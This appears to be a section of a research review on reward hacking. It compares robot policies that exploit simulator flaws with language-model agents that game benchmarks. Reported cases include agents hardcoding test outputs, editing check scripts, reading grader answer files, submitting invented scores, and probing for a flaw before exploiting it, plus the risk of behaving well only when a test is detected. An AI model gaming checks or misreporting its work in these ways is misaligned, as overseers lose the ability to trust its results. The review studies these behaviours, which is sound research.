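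A policy can also start exploiting a fault without becoming better at exploiting it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), language models returned to reward hacking after a period of solving problems properly. When the researchers made the problems easier, a model that could solve many of them kept doing so properly, but a weaker model still returned to hacking. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count toward each training update, and both models returned to hacking sooner. This supports the explanation suggested by the Minecraft case, that skill at the real task protects against exploits because the policy can get reward by doing the task properly. Similarly, box surfing in hide-and-seek appeared only after the hiders had blocked an easier way to win.

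### Gap, true return and frequency

The table sorts the results by the three measures of exploitation, where the gap is the one between training score and true return.

| Study | What varied | Gap | True return | Frequency of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Network size | Not directly comparable, as the two rewards used different scales | Fell in five of nine cases | Not reported |
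| Monaci and colleagues | Network design and earlier training | Similar for the two stronger agents | Slightly higher for the strongest | Not reported |
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Learning method | About twice as large for the better learner | Higher for the better learner, in other simulators | Not reported |
| Gao and colleagues | Network size | Almost unchanged | Peaked at almost the same KL divergence | Not reported |
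| Gao and colleagues | Amount of optimization | Grew | Rose, then fell | Not reported |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Length of training | Grew with a weak grader | Leveled off with a weak grader | Share of wrongly credited criteria rose |
| Raychev and colleagues | Network size | Not directly comparable | Higher peak but earlier decline, with a reasoning judge | Not reported |

The table excludes Kadian and colleagues, who measured the gap and true return but did not vary capability, and Truong and colleagues, who changed the simulator along with the length of training. The evidence is fairly consistent that more optimization against a fixed fault widens the gap, but it is mixed on larger networks. Only Mahmoud and colleagues tracked anything like frequency, and they counted criteria within answers instead of whole attempts.

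## Domain randomization and tests against reality

Robotics researchers often deal with simulator errors through domain randomization, which means training a policy in many versions of a simulator whose physics or appearance varies at random. At the start of each attempt, a program draws the simulator's parameters ξ from a distribution p. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average return:

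maximize E[ J(π, ξ) ] over policies π, with ξ drawn from p

A behavior that works at only one value of friction scores badly in most versions of the simulator, so training rarely favors it. Using more versions also lowers the simulation optimization bias. Both advantages depend on the designers choosing a p that includes something close to reality.

### Varied appearance and physics

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, varied only the simulated camera images. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single image. Each training image had random colors and patterns on every surface, random lighting, a slightly different camera position and up to ten irrelevant objects. The images did not look like photographs, but the researchers hoped the variation was wide enough to include real photographs.

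On 480 webcam images, the network's average error was about 1.5 centimeters, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. A robot that used its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply if the images used fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving irrelevant objects out of the training images raised the error in cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters, while fixing the camera's position made much less difference.

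In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) later trained networks to estimate a cube's orientation from camera images, with and without domain randomization. Without randomization, the average error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With it, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. The network trained without randomization therefore relied on something peculiar to the rendered images, though the experiment doesn't show what.

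In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the simulator's physics while training a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomized 95 parameters, some over very wide ranges. For example, each part of the arm could have between a quarter and four times its normal mass. They made little effort to match the simulator to the real arm.

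| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized training, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized training, with the last eight observations and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized training, without memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No randomization, without memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The policy with memory did just as well with a packet of chips stuck to the bottom of the puck. Training without random sensor noise reduced its success rate on the real robot to 25 percent, and training with a fixed time between actions reduced it to 29 percent. Keeping the masses of the arm's parts constant in training reduced it only to 64 percent.

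Peng and colleagues randomized the simulator's physics partly because policies tend to exploit a simulator's peculiarities. But the policy trained without randomization also failed in about half of the randomized simulations, so it may just have been too closely tuned to one set of physics.

Randomization made a similar difference in OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), in which a robot hand turned a block to one target orientation after another. The score was the number of targets reached in a row, up to 50. On the real hand, the median was 13 for the policy trained with all the randomizations and 0 for the one trained with none. Leaving out either the varied physics parameters or the effects the researchers added because the physics engine lacked them reduced the median to 2. The fully randomized policy had a median of 50 in simulation, so much of the reality gap remained.

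### Widening the range automatically

Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of work, and the result can go out of date. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the 2018 policy again after changes to the hand and its surroundings, its average fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0. They developed automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Training starts in a single simulator that matches measurements of the real robot.
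2. The program regularly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random and tests the policy there.
3. If the average score over enough of these tests exceeds an upper threshold, the program moves that edge outward. If the score falls below a lower threshold, it moves the edge inward.
4. The policy keeps training on simulators drawn from the current ranges.

By the end of training, gravity could range from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth. The table shows the results for turning a block. Small, medium and large are versions saved at successive points in one training run, while the two largest versions come from longer runs with more computing power. The simulated scores come from a separate set of randomized simulators that the researchers designed by hand.

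| Randomization | Average simulated score | Average real score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 39.8 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 | 19.6 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 | 31.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| Automatic, extra large | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 | 14.7 |

The policy with hand-chosen ranges and the large automatic one both trained for about 14 days, with the same network and settings. Their simulated scores were similar, but the automatic one scored about five times as high on the real hand. Each real score is an average of only ten attempts, but the gap between the two is large compared with the statistical uncertainty.

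If capability means length of training, the automatic policies are evidence that more capable policies don't have to do worse in reality. Their real scores rose at every stage, and the policy with the highest simulated score had the smallest gap between simulated and real scores. However, the randomization ranges widened as training continued, so the experiment doesn't show what effect longer training in a fixed set of simulators would have had.

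The harder task was to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the best policy completed at least half of the solution in six of ten real attempts, and all of it in two. A policy trained with hand-chosen randomization ranges never got halfway.

### Policies that test their surroundings

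Memory helps because a policy can learn during an attempt which version of the simulator it is in. Akkaya and colleagues trained a small network to read the cube policy's memory and predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The network's accuracy started near chance and rose above 80 percent as the policy handled the cube. The network could hardly predict the cube's mass, which probably matters less for this task. The policy also sped up, from about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of the cube to eventually about 4. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down again and then recovered.

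This ability weakens randomization as a defense against exploits. Suppose a share q of the simulators have a certain flaw. Exploiting it adds B to the return where it is present, and trying to exploit it costs C where it isn't. A policy that always tries gains on average

qB − (1 − q)C

With q = 0.1, B = 20 and C = 5, this is 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, so training discourages the exploit. But a policy with memory can first test for the flaw and exploit it only where the test succeeds. If the test costs c = 0.5 in every simulator, its average gain is

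qB − c = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5

Training therefore favors testing for the flaw and then exploiting it where it exists. With these payoffs, averaging deters a fixed policy from exploiting the flaw if fewer than 20 percent of the simulators have it, but deters an adaptive policy only if fewer than 2.5 percent do. A more capable policy might also find a test that gives up less reward, which would lower the 2.5 percent limit.

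On a real robot this may do little harm. The policy tests for the flaw, doesn't find it and falls back on the intended behavior, so the test lowers its return by only 0.5 points. Its simulated return overstates its true return by 2 points, but it still does the task. It could do more harm if the test is dangerous, such as striking a limb against the floor, or if something in the real world resembles the flaw. The consequences would be different in varied safety scenarios, where a model might learn to behave well only after finding signs of a test.

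The robot experiments show that policies adapt to ordinary differences such as the size of a cube. They didn't test for policies that exploit a flaw in only some simulators, so it isn't known how often this happens.

### When to stop training

Muratore and colleagues developed a rule for deciding when a policy has trained on enough simulators. It estimates the optimality gap, which is how far a candidate policy π_c falls short of the best policy on average over all simulators:

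G = max J(π) − J(π_c)

Nobody can run every possible simulator, so the rule uses a random sample of them. On average, the estimate is too high by exactly the simulation optimization bias, which makes it cautious. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a candidate policy on a random set of simulators.
2. Make several copies of the candidate and train each one further on its own new set of simulators. These are the reference policies.
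3. Run the candidate in each reference policy's simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference policy does.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average difference.
5. Stop if this limit is no higher than a chosen threshold β. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

If further training on new simulators barely improves on the candidate, the candidate probably wasn't relying on peculiarities of the simulators it was trained on. But the difference may also be small because the reference policies learned badly. The procedure also takes a lot of training data. With five reference policies, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only a sixth of the data goes into the policy that the robot will use.

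Muratore and colleagues tested the stopping rule on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained without randomization solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the real machines in 38 of 40 attempts with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies trained with the rule usually succeeded, but so did policies from another randomization method that didn't use it, so the results are better evidence for randomization than for the rule.

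### Flaws that randomization misses

The stopping rule assumes that reality is one of the versions the program could draw. Muratore and colleagues found that all their policies had more trouble with the real cart than with the ball, and suspected a worn plastic gear that their simulator didn't model. Similarly, blocks sometimes caught on screw holes in OpenAI's robot hand that the simulated hand didn't have, and the policy had never practiced freeing them.

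The same limitation applies to exploits such as box surfing, which survived random layout changes in hide-and-seek. Designers are also least likely to vary a flaw they don't know about.

According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), known theoretical limits on the reality gap under domain randomization apply only to policies that choose from a finite set of actions. Most robot controllers choose from a continuous range, such as any motor voltage between two values, so these limits don't cover them.

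Wide ranges also make learning slower. OpenAI's block policy needed about 3 years of simulated practice without randomization and about 100 years with it to reach the same performance. In the later cube project, policies trained on fixed ranges took longer to learn when those ranges were wider. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that a hard enough task would become impossible to learn this way, because an untrained policy would almost never succeed and so would have nothing to learn from. Widening the ranges gradually avoids some of this difficulty.

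Randomization can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose a fast gait earns 12 points on a rough floor and 0 on a slippery one, while a slow gait earns 7 on either. If half of the simulated floors are slippery, the fast gait averages 6, so training selects the slow one. A robot that will only ever walk on rough floors then earns 7 points instead of 12. A policy with memory could avoid this loss by testing the floor first, so the same ability that makes selective exploits possible also reduces this drawback of randomization.

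*ARSTAG* (2026) measured how domain randomization helped and hurt a simulated robot learning to grasp a screw. Leaving varied backgrounds out of the training data raised success from 72.5 to 87.5 percent in tests where the background stayed the same, but cut it from 77.5 percent to zero where the background varied. Leaving out variation in the table's size and position and the height of the robot's torso brought the same gain in unchanged scenes, but success in varied ones fell only to 70 percent. Randomizing backgrounds was therefore clearly worthwhile, and randomizing geometry less clearly so.

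### Recent robots

Several experiments from 2026 found large benefits from randomization, although most were run in simulation. In *VLK* (2026), a simulated humanoid walked under changing light and camera positions. It succeeded in 41 percent of attempts without visual randomization and 90 percent with it. Randomizing only the lighting raised success to 87 percent. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) reports that a simulated excavator's success rate fell below 70 percent when either the soil or the obstacles were not varied, and to about 80 percent when the camera settings were not varied.

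In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without domain randomization kept the robot upright in its own simulator about as often as a policy trained with it did in randomized simulators. When the policy trained without randomization controlled the physical bicycle, the robot vibrated strongly and fell over immediately.

Broadly trained models may need less randomization. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) tested robot control in simulated scenes with and without random changes. When the scenes varied, the success rate of π0.5, a robot-control model, fell by 19 to 32 percentage points in every task category. The success rates of agents built on three foundation models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, changed by at most 8 points per category, sometimes for the better, even though the agents had practiced only in unchanged scenes.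 This suggests some capable systems rely less on the details of their practice environment. But the systems also differed in how they controlled the robot, so general ability may not be the reason.

### The case against randomization

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the robotics company Apptronik and a University of Texas researcher, argues that domain randomization makes policies too conservative and has "fallen out of practice". According to the paper, teams now measure their robots carefully and build one very accurate simulator instead. But that simulator takes so much work to build that a team can hardly switch to another.

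Morgenstein and colleagues also argue that accurate physics can hinder learning, especially for large robots. A policy learns by trying random movements, and a heavy robot needs stiff joint control to hold itself up. By their estimate, the required stiffness grows with the fourth power of the robot's size, while the motors' maximum torque grows with the third. A robot twice as large therefore needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque. Its random movements soon reach the motors' limits, and the policy learns little from those movements.

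Their solution is to train in two simulators. A policy first learns to walk in a simplified simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits, while another network learns to predict how the robot's body will move next. A second policy then trains in the accurate simulator, where it earns reward for following those predicted movements. The robot uses this second policy. If the first policy learned a movement that only works with unlimited torque, the second policy would have to find a feasible version of it.

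The paper's evidence is a single case study with Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. The paper gives no success rates on the real robot and doesn't compare the method with randomization or with training directly in the accurate simulator. Later work contradicts the claim that randomization has fallen out of use. *SwingBot* (2026), about a humanoid that swings from bar to bar, calls randomization a key ingredient for transferring skills to the real robot. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) uses it for a humanoid with extra limbs.

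Morgenstein and colleagues may still be right that very wide ranges are less common. *SwingBot* varied the mass of most body parts by only 10 percent, and *Humanoid SRL* varied motor strength by 5 percent, compared with Peng and colleagues' fourfold changes in mass. The robots and tasks differ, but some teams seem to combine careful measurement with modest randomization.

Another approach is to adjust the simulator according to how well its policies work in reality. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, describe two nested learning problems. The inner one trains a policy in a simulator with settings θ. The outer one runs that policy in the real environment and changes θ to raise its return there, even if the simulator's predictions become less accurate. A policy that exploited a flaw would get a lower return in the real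 environment, so the outer problem would tend to change the settings that rewarded the exploit. This works only if some adjustable setting affects the flaw, and it requires trials in the real environment. Anand and colleagues have tested the method only on simple simulated examples.

### Checking simulated success with a camera

Developers also use simulators to decide whether a finished system is ready, and flaws can mislead them. Comparing the results with reality is difficult. *LocoManiLab* (2026) pairs three simulated tasks with real ones on a humanoid robot, but the layouts and definitions of success don't match exactly. The pairs can therefore show whether policies perform consistently in the two settings, but not whether a simulated success rate is correct.

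In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared individual results instead. They sent the same commands to smart-home lights in a simulator and in a real home, where a camera monitored the lights. All 240 trials passed in the simulator. In 42 of them, the camera showed the real light in the wrong state when it was checked, a fraction of a second after the command. Most of these lights were still on after a command to turn them off. In 20 trials, the home's own software reported the wrong state. There were no failures once the lights had settled.

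Whether the simulator was right therefore depended on what "success" meant and when someone checked. The delay hardly matters for a lamp, but it could matter for an appliance such as a heater, or for an agent that immediately uses the result to choose its next action.

A second simulator caught none of the failures that the first one missed. Zhan and colleagues compared both simulators with 160 of the recorded real trials. The second one updates only every tenth of a second, so it could not assess the 40 trials with the earliest checks. On the other 120, the two simulators always gave the same result, and both passed 21 trials in which the camera had recorded a failure. Both leave out the same delay, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The first simulator wrongly passed 18.8 percent of all 160 trials. Requiring a pass from both lowered that rate to 17.5 percent, but only because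 the 40 trials that the second simulator could not assess were no longer counted.

These trials followed fixed plans, and nobody trained an agent to pass them. They measured a simulator flaw rather than an exploit, and they don't show whether more capable agents would be affected more. When a language-model agent planned the actions itself, the camera caught failures in 12 of 32 trials that the simulator had passed. The checks were timed differently, so this rate isn't comparable with the earlier one.

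Zhan and colleagues also used past failures to predict which simulated passes would fail in reality. Their predictions beat a simpler method that ignored which property of the light was under test in all 11 test sessions. But a lookup table of each device's past response times did even better in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting. Real measurements were useful in both cases, though they may not carry over to another home. At two other sites, the reported and settled states were correct in all 200 trials, because the devices there reported a change only after confirming it. The cameras at those sites could not time changes of less than a second, so the same brief failures might have gone unnoticed.

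## Flaw exploitation by language-model agents of different capability

For a language model that writes software, automatic tests often take the place of a simulator. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each problem comes in a folder with four files: the problem statement, a template for the program, a list of test inputs with their correct outputs, and a script that runs the program and checks its outputs against the list. The agent can read, edit and run all of them. Its job is to write a program that works for any valid input, but it can also pass the tests by copying the listed outputs into its program or by editing the script.

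A program's score on the visible tests corresponds to simulated return, and how well it works for a user corresponds to true return. Researchers often estimate true return with hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues held back 30 percent of the tests for each problem, up to ten. Three programs by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still passed every visible and hidden test with shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general.

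Other flaws come from stray files or graders that check too little. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which normally takes about eight steps. It found a file of the grader's data that contained the answers and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script only looked for three scores and a model file, and submitted invented scores and an empty file.

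When a task is based on an old software bug, the fix may already be online. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this kind of opening a task loophole and argues that evaluators increasingly need to consider such loopholes as models get better at solving problems.

### Three conflicting results

More capable models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores in *SpecBench*. But they generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench* by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) and in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 report from the coding-software company Cursor.

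| Study | Tasks | Measure | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpecBench* | 30 programs to build from a description | Visible test score minus hidden test score | Smaller gaps |
| Zhong and colleagues | 349 real bugs and 103 contest problems, with tests that contradict the instructions | Share of impossible tasks passed | Generally more cheating, but less in newer Claude models |
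| Jain | Real bugs from public software projects | Drop in score when agents can't look up the published fix | Larger drops in newer Claude models, but not in GPT models |

The programs in *SpecBench* range from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the description already requires. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did better on the hidden ones.

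However, the gap between the two scores includes more than exploits. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the visible tests' inputs in a stored table, which is clearly an exploit. Other agents wrote features that worked separately but didn't share data. A model that is bad at large programs could make that mistake while honestly trying to do the task, just as a robot can walk more slowly on its real battery without exploiting anything. Weaker models could therefore have larger gaps even if they are no more likely to exploit flaws.

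Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making their tasks impossible. They changed the tests to contradict the instructions, for example by requiring a count of 3 where the right answer is 2. The prompt told agents to stop and report any faulty test, so an agent that passed had cheated. In one version of the tasks with real bugs, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and o3 49 percent. In another version, GPT-5's rate was 76 percent, but on similarly altered contest problems it was 2.9 percent.

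An agent counts as cheating in this benchmark only if its cheating works, which can take skill. One test required the same value to equal two different words, so GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any text. A weaker model that tried something similar and failed would be counted as honest. Stronger models' higher cheating rates may therefore partly reflect greater skill.

Jain compared models' scores at fixing real bugs before and after cutting off two sources of answers. The stricter setup removed the project's history, which sometimes contained the fix, and blocked internet access except to approved sites that supply software packages. The table shows the results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bugs in several programming languages, with each model at the highest effort setting tested.

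| Model | Normal score | Score in the stricter setup | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Opus 4.8 fixed bugs better than Opus 4.6, but by 6 points rather than the apparent 15. Both the true return and the gap between apparent and true return grew. Greater skill can't fully explain the larger gaps, though, because Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the lowest score in the stricter setup but a larger drop than either GPT model. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of real bugs, its score fell by 20.7 points, compared with 14.1 for Opus 4.8.

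A drop in score can also greatly understate how often a model exploits a flaw. An automated review of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro found that 63 percent of its successful fixes were copies of the known solution. It solved 87.1 percent of the tasks, so it copied the fix for about 55 percent of all tasks. But its score fell by only 14 points in the stricter setup, so it could probably have fixed about three quarters of the bugs whose fixes it copied without copying.

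*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), by researchers at two Chinese universities and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports a similar result. After they closed four kinds of loophole in SWE-bench Pro, one of the highest-ranked models scored more than 21 points lower.

### When an honest solution exists

Exploits were much rarer in Gabor and colleagues' contest problems, most of which have honest solutions. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 cheated 0.7 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 2.1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.7 percent. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, the rates were 44, 33 and 22 percent respectively, though nine problems are too few for a reliable comparison. In a separate test of ten models, Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend by release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones exploited flaws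 less.

Thaman tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as cleaning data and speeding up slow programs. Each task had a standard and a harder version. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard version | Exploit rate, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
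| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 exploited flaws in the standard version. The two least capable models in the table also had very different exploit rates.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in 21 text-based games so that a program could detect each one. Some games had a bug in the rules or a hidden file with the solution. In two-player games, an agent could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Among the twelve models tested, average exploit rates ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

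Roth and colleagues also recorded how often each model won without cheating, a rough measure of capability. Across the twelve models, win rate and exploit rate had a correlation of only 0.33. Without Gemma 4, the model that won least often, the correlation falls to 0.08. A model's exploit rate also varies widely between flaws. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the hidden solution file but exploited the planted bugs in 28 percent of its runs.

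### Ability and tendency

These benchmarks can disagree even about two models that are equally inclined to exploit flaws. Suppose that a model first tries to do a task properly and considers an exploit only if it fails. Let s be the chance that it solves the task honestly, t the chance that it tries an exploit after failing, and a the chance that the exploit works. The share of tasks on which it successfully exploits a flaw is

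(1 − s) × t × a

Only t measures the model's tendency to exploit flaws, while a measures its ability to do so. For example, a weaker model might have s = 0.4 and a = 0.3, and a stronger one s = 0.8 and a = 0.9, with t = 0.5 for both. On impossible tasks, s is 0 for both models, and if the exploit takes no skill, a is 1 for both.

| Type of benchmark | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
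| Solvable tasks, difficult exploit | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible tasks, difficult exploit | 15% | 45% |
| Solvable tasks, easy exploit | 30% | 10% |

The stronger model exploits flaws as often as the weaker one, three times as often or a third as often, depending on the benchmark. This variation may explain some of the disagreement between published results. Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks resemble the second row, and Gabor and colleagues' ordinary problems, where an agent can open the file with the answers, resemble the third row.

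However, real models also exploit flaws when they have other options. Opus 4.8 copied many fixes that it could probably have written itself. Thaman also tried removing flaws, for example by hiding unnecessary files and checking each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks solved fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, so most of the exploits were probably unnecessary. A model may exploit a flaw because that takes less work, even if it could do the task honestly.

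Counting attempted exploits, including those that fail, measures tendency more directly. Gabor and colleagues found that Claude Code sometimes wrote a few correct outputs into its program but still failed the visible tests. A benchmark that counts only passing programs would miss these attempts.

Another option is to use exploits that require little skill. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings designed this way. In one, an agent has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. The grading program checks only the format, so the agent can pass by inventing a summary. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Even so, some of the weaker models struggled to get far enough in the article task to use the exploit.

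All the frontier models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited flaws in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Sonnet 3.7 had a much worse record in Gabor and colleagues' programming tests, so a model's tendency to exploit flaws can vary with the kind of task.

### Harder tasks

If models exploit flaws more on harder tasks, an old benchmark can make newer models look more honest than they are, because its tasks are easier for them. Gabor and colleagues give this as a possible explanation for the decline in exploitation among Anthropic's models, whose exploits may have moved to harder tasks.

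Thaman tested the effect of difficulty by giving models more data, tighter limits and misleading files, while leaving the available exploits unchanged. Honest solutions typically took 23 steps in the harder versions, compared with 12 in the standard ones. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, although the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models were not statistically significant on their own.

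Roth and colleagues found a similar pattern in three puzzles, which they made harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Most models exploited flaws more as the puzzles became harder. In a separate experiment with ten consecutive games of Wordle, models often needed several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

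By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier bugs. The two patterns are compatible. As ordinary tasks get harder, exploits become more attractive because honest solutions are harder to find. Impossible tasks have no honest solution, so difficulty only changes how much effort cheating takes. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents need more time to understand complicated software, even just to cheat.

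In *SpecBench*, the 90th-percentile gap across runs rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and longer programs also give agents more chances to make honest mistakes.

Results for the same model vary widely with the task. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Jain's stricter setup. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the independent evaluator METR found the model attempting reward hacking in about 80 percent of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, another software benchmark. The two numbers are not directly comparable because METR counted attempts, while Jain measured lost points. GPT-5's rate of reward hacking also varied widely, from 2.3 percent (18 of 789 attempts) in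 METR's tests on software and research tasks to more than half of Zhong and colleagues' impossible bugs.

Task difficulty doesn't explain the large differences between model families in Thaman's experiment. Opus 4.5 exploited flaws less often in the harder tasks (1.2 percent) than o3 did in the standard ones (11.8 percent). A better comparison would give each model tasks chosen so that all the models have the same rate of honest success, and then count every attempt to exploit a flaw.

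### The effect of reinforcement learning

Two models with similar capability may behave differently because of how developers trained them. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same design and initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman found that R1-Zero solved only slightly more tasks but exploited flaws about 23 times as often, with a similar difference in all four types of task. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because other parts of the later training also differed.

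Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All four exploited flaws more often after the training, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in programming tasks and 43 percent in other tasks.

Developers had trained all the later models on mathematics and programming problems, so the models may have learned exploits that earned reward in similar environments. Reinforcement learning might also encourage exploits without rewarding any of them, for instance by teaching models to think more about how to get a high score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations because they had no access to the training environments.

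More reasoning at inference time had a smaller effect. All six models tested at both low and high effort exploited flaws more often at high effort, but for three the difference was within statistical uncertainty. In Jain's results, Opus 4.8's score fell by 4 to 5 points at the three lower effort settings and by 8 to 9 points at the two highest. More effort gives a model more opportunities to find a flaw, but also more time to solve the task properly.

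Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce high exploit rates. Thaman points out that the Claude 4.5 models were also trained with it and had exploit rates of zero in the standard tasks. He calls these models production-aligned because their training combined reinforcement learning with other methods meant to make them safe and helpful. This label is less precise than a measurement of how much reinforcement learning each model received, but developers rarely publish that information.

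The reward during training probably matters too. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research told a version of o3 what the developers wanted and what the grader would reward, and tested cases where the two conflicted. The model increasingly favored the grader as training progressed.

### Successive models from the same developer

Anthropic's newer models have usually exploited flaws less than its older ones in tests designed to detect exploitation, but not in Jain's experiment. The table shows the exploit rates of older and newer models in the same tests, except for the last row, which shows the drop in score.

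| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's programming tasks that invite exploits | Claude Sonnet 4: 14% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 1% |
| Anthropic's impossible programming tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same tasks, with an instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Anthropic's impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
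| The same tasks, with an instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
| Independent tests with planted exploits | Claude Opus 5.5: about 30% | Claude Fable 5.2: about 10% |
| Jain's bugs in several programming languages | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.3 points | Claude Opus 4.8: 9.1 points |

The results for Sonnet 4 and 4.5 come from Anthropic's reports, as Gabor and colleagues summarize them, and those for Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable frontier model in April 2026, when the company published its *System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks. A more capable model thus had a lower exploit rate even on impossible tasks, where being better at honest solutions could not help it.

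One possible reason is that developers train models against exploits they know about. Jain's result would fit this explanation if Anthropic had focused on cheating in tests and paid less attention to published fixes. But looking up a published fix is often sensible in ordinary work, and it counts as an exploit only because the benchmark measures whether a model can work out the fix on its own. Opus 4.8 may simply have been better at searching for published fixes.

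*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post based on a few days of work, reports the independent tests. Fable 5.2 had an exploit rate near zero in almost all the environments, and most of its cheating was in two of them. However, some of its solutions that at first looked honest used different numbers from those it had reported. It also exploited a weak grader in a separate programming task. The post concludes that Fable 5.2 still exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, and had improved mainly on the planted exploits.

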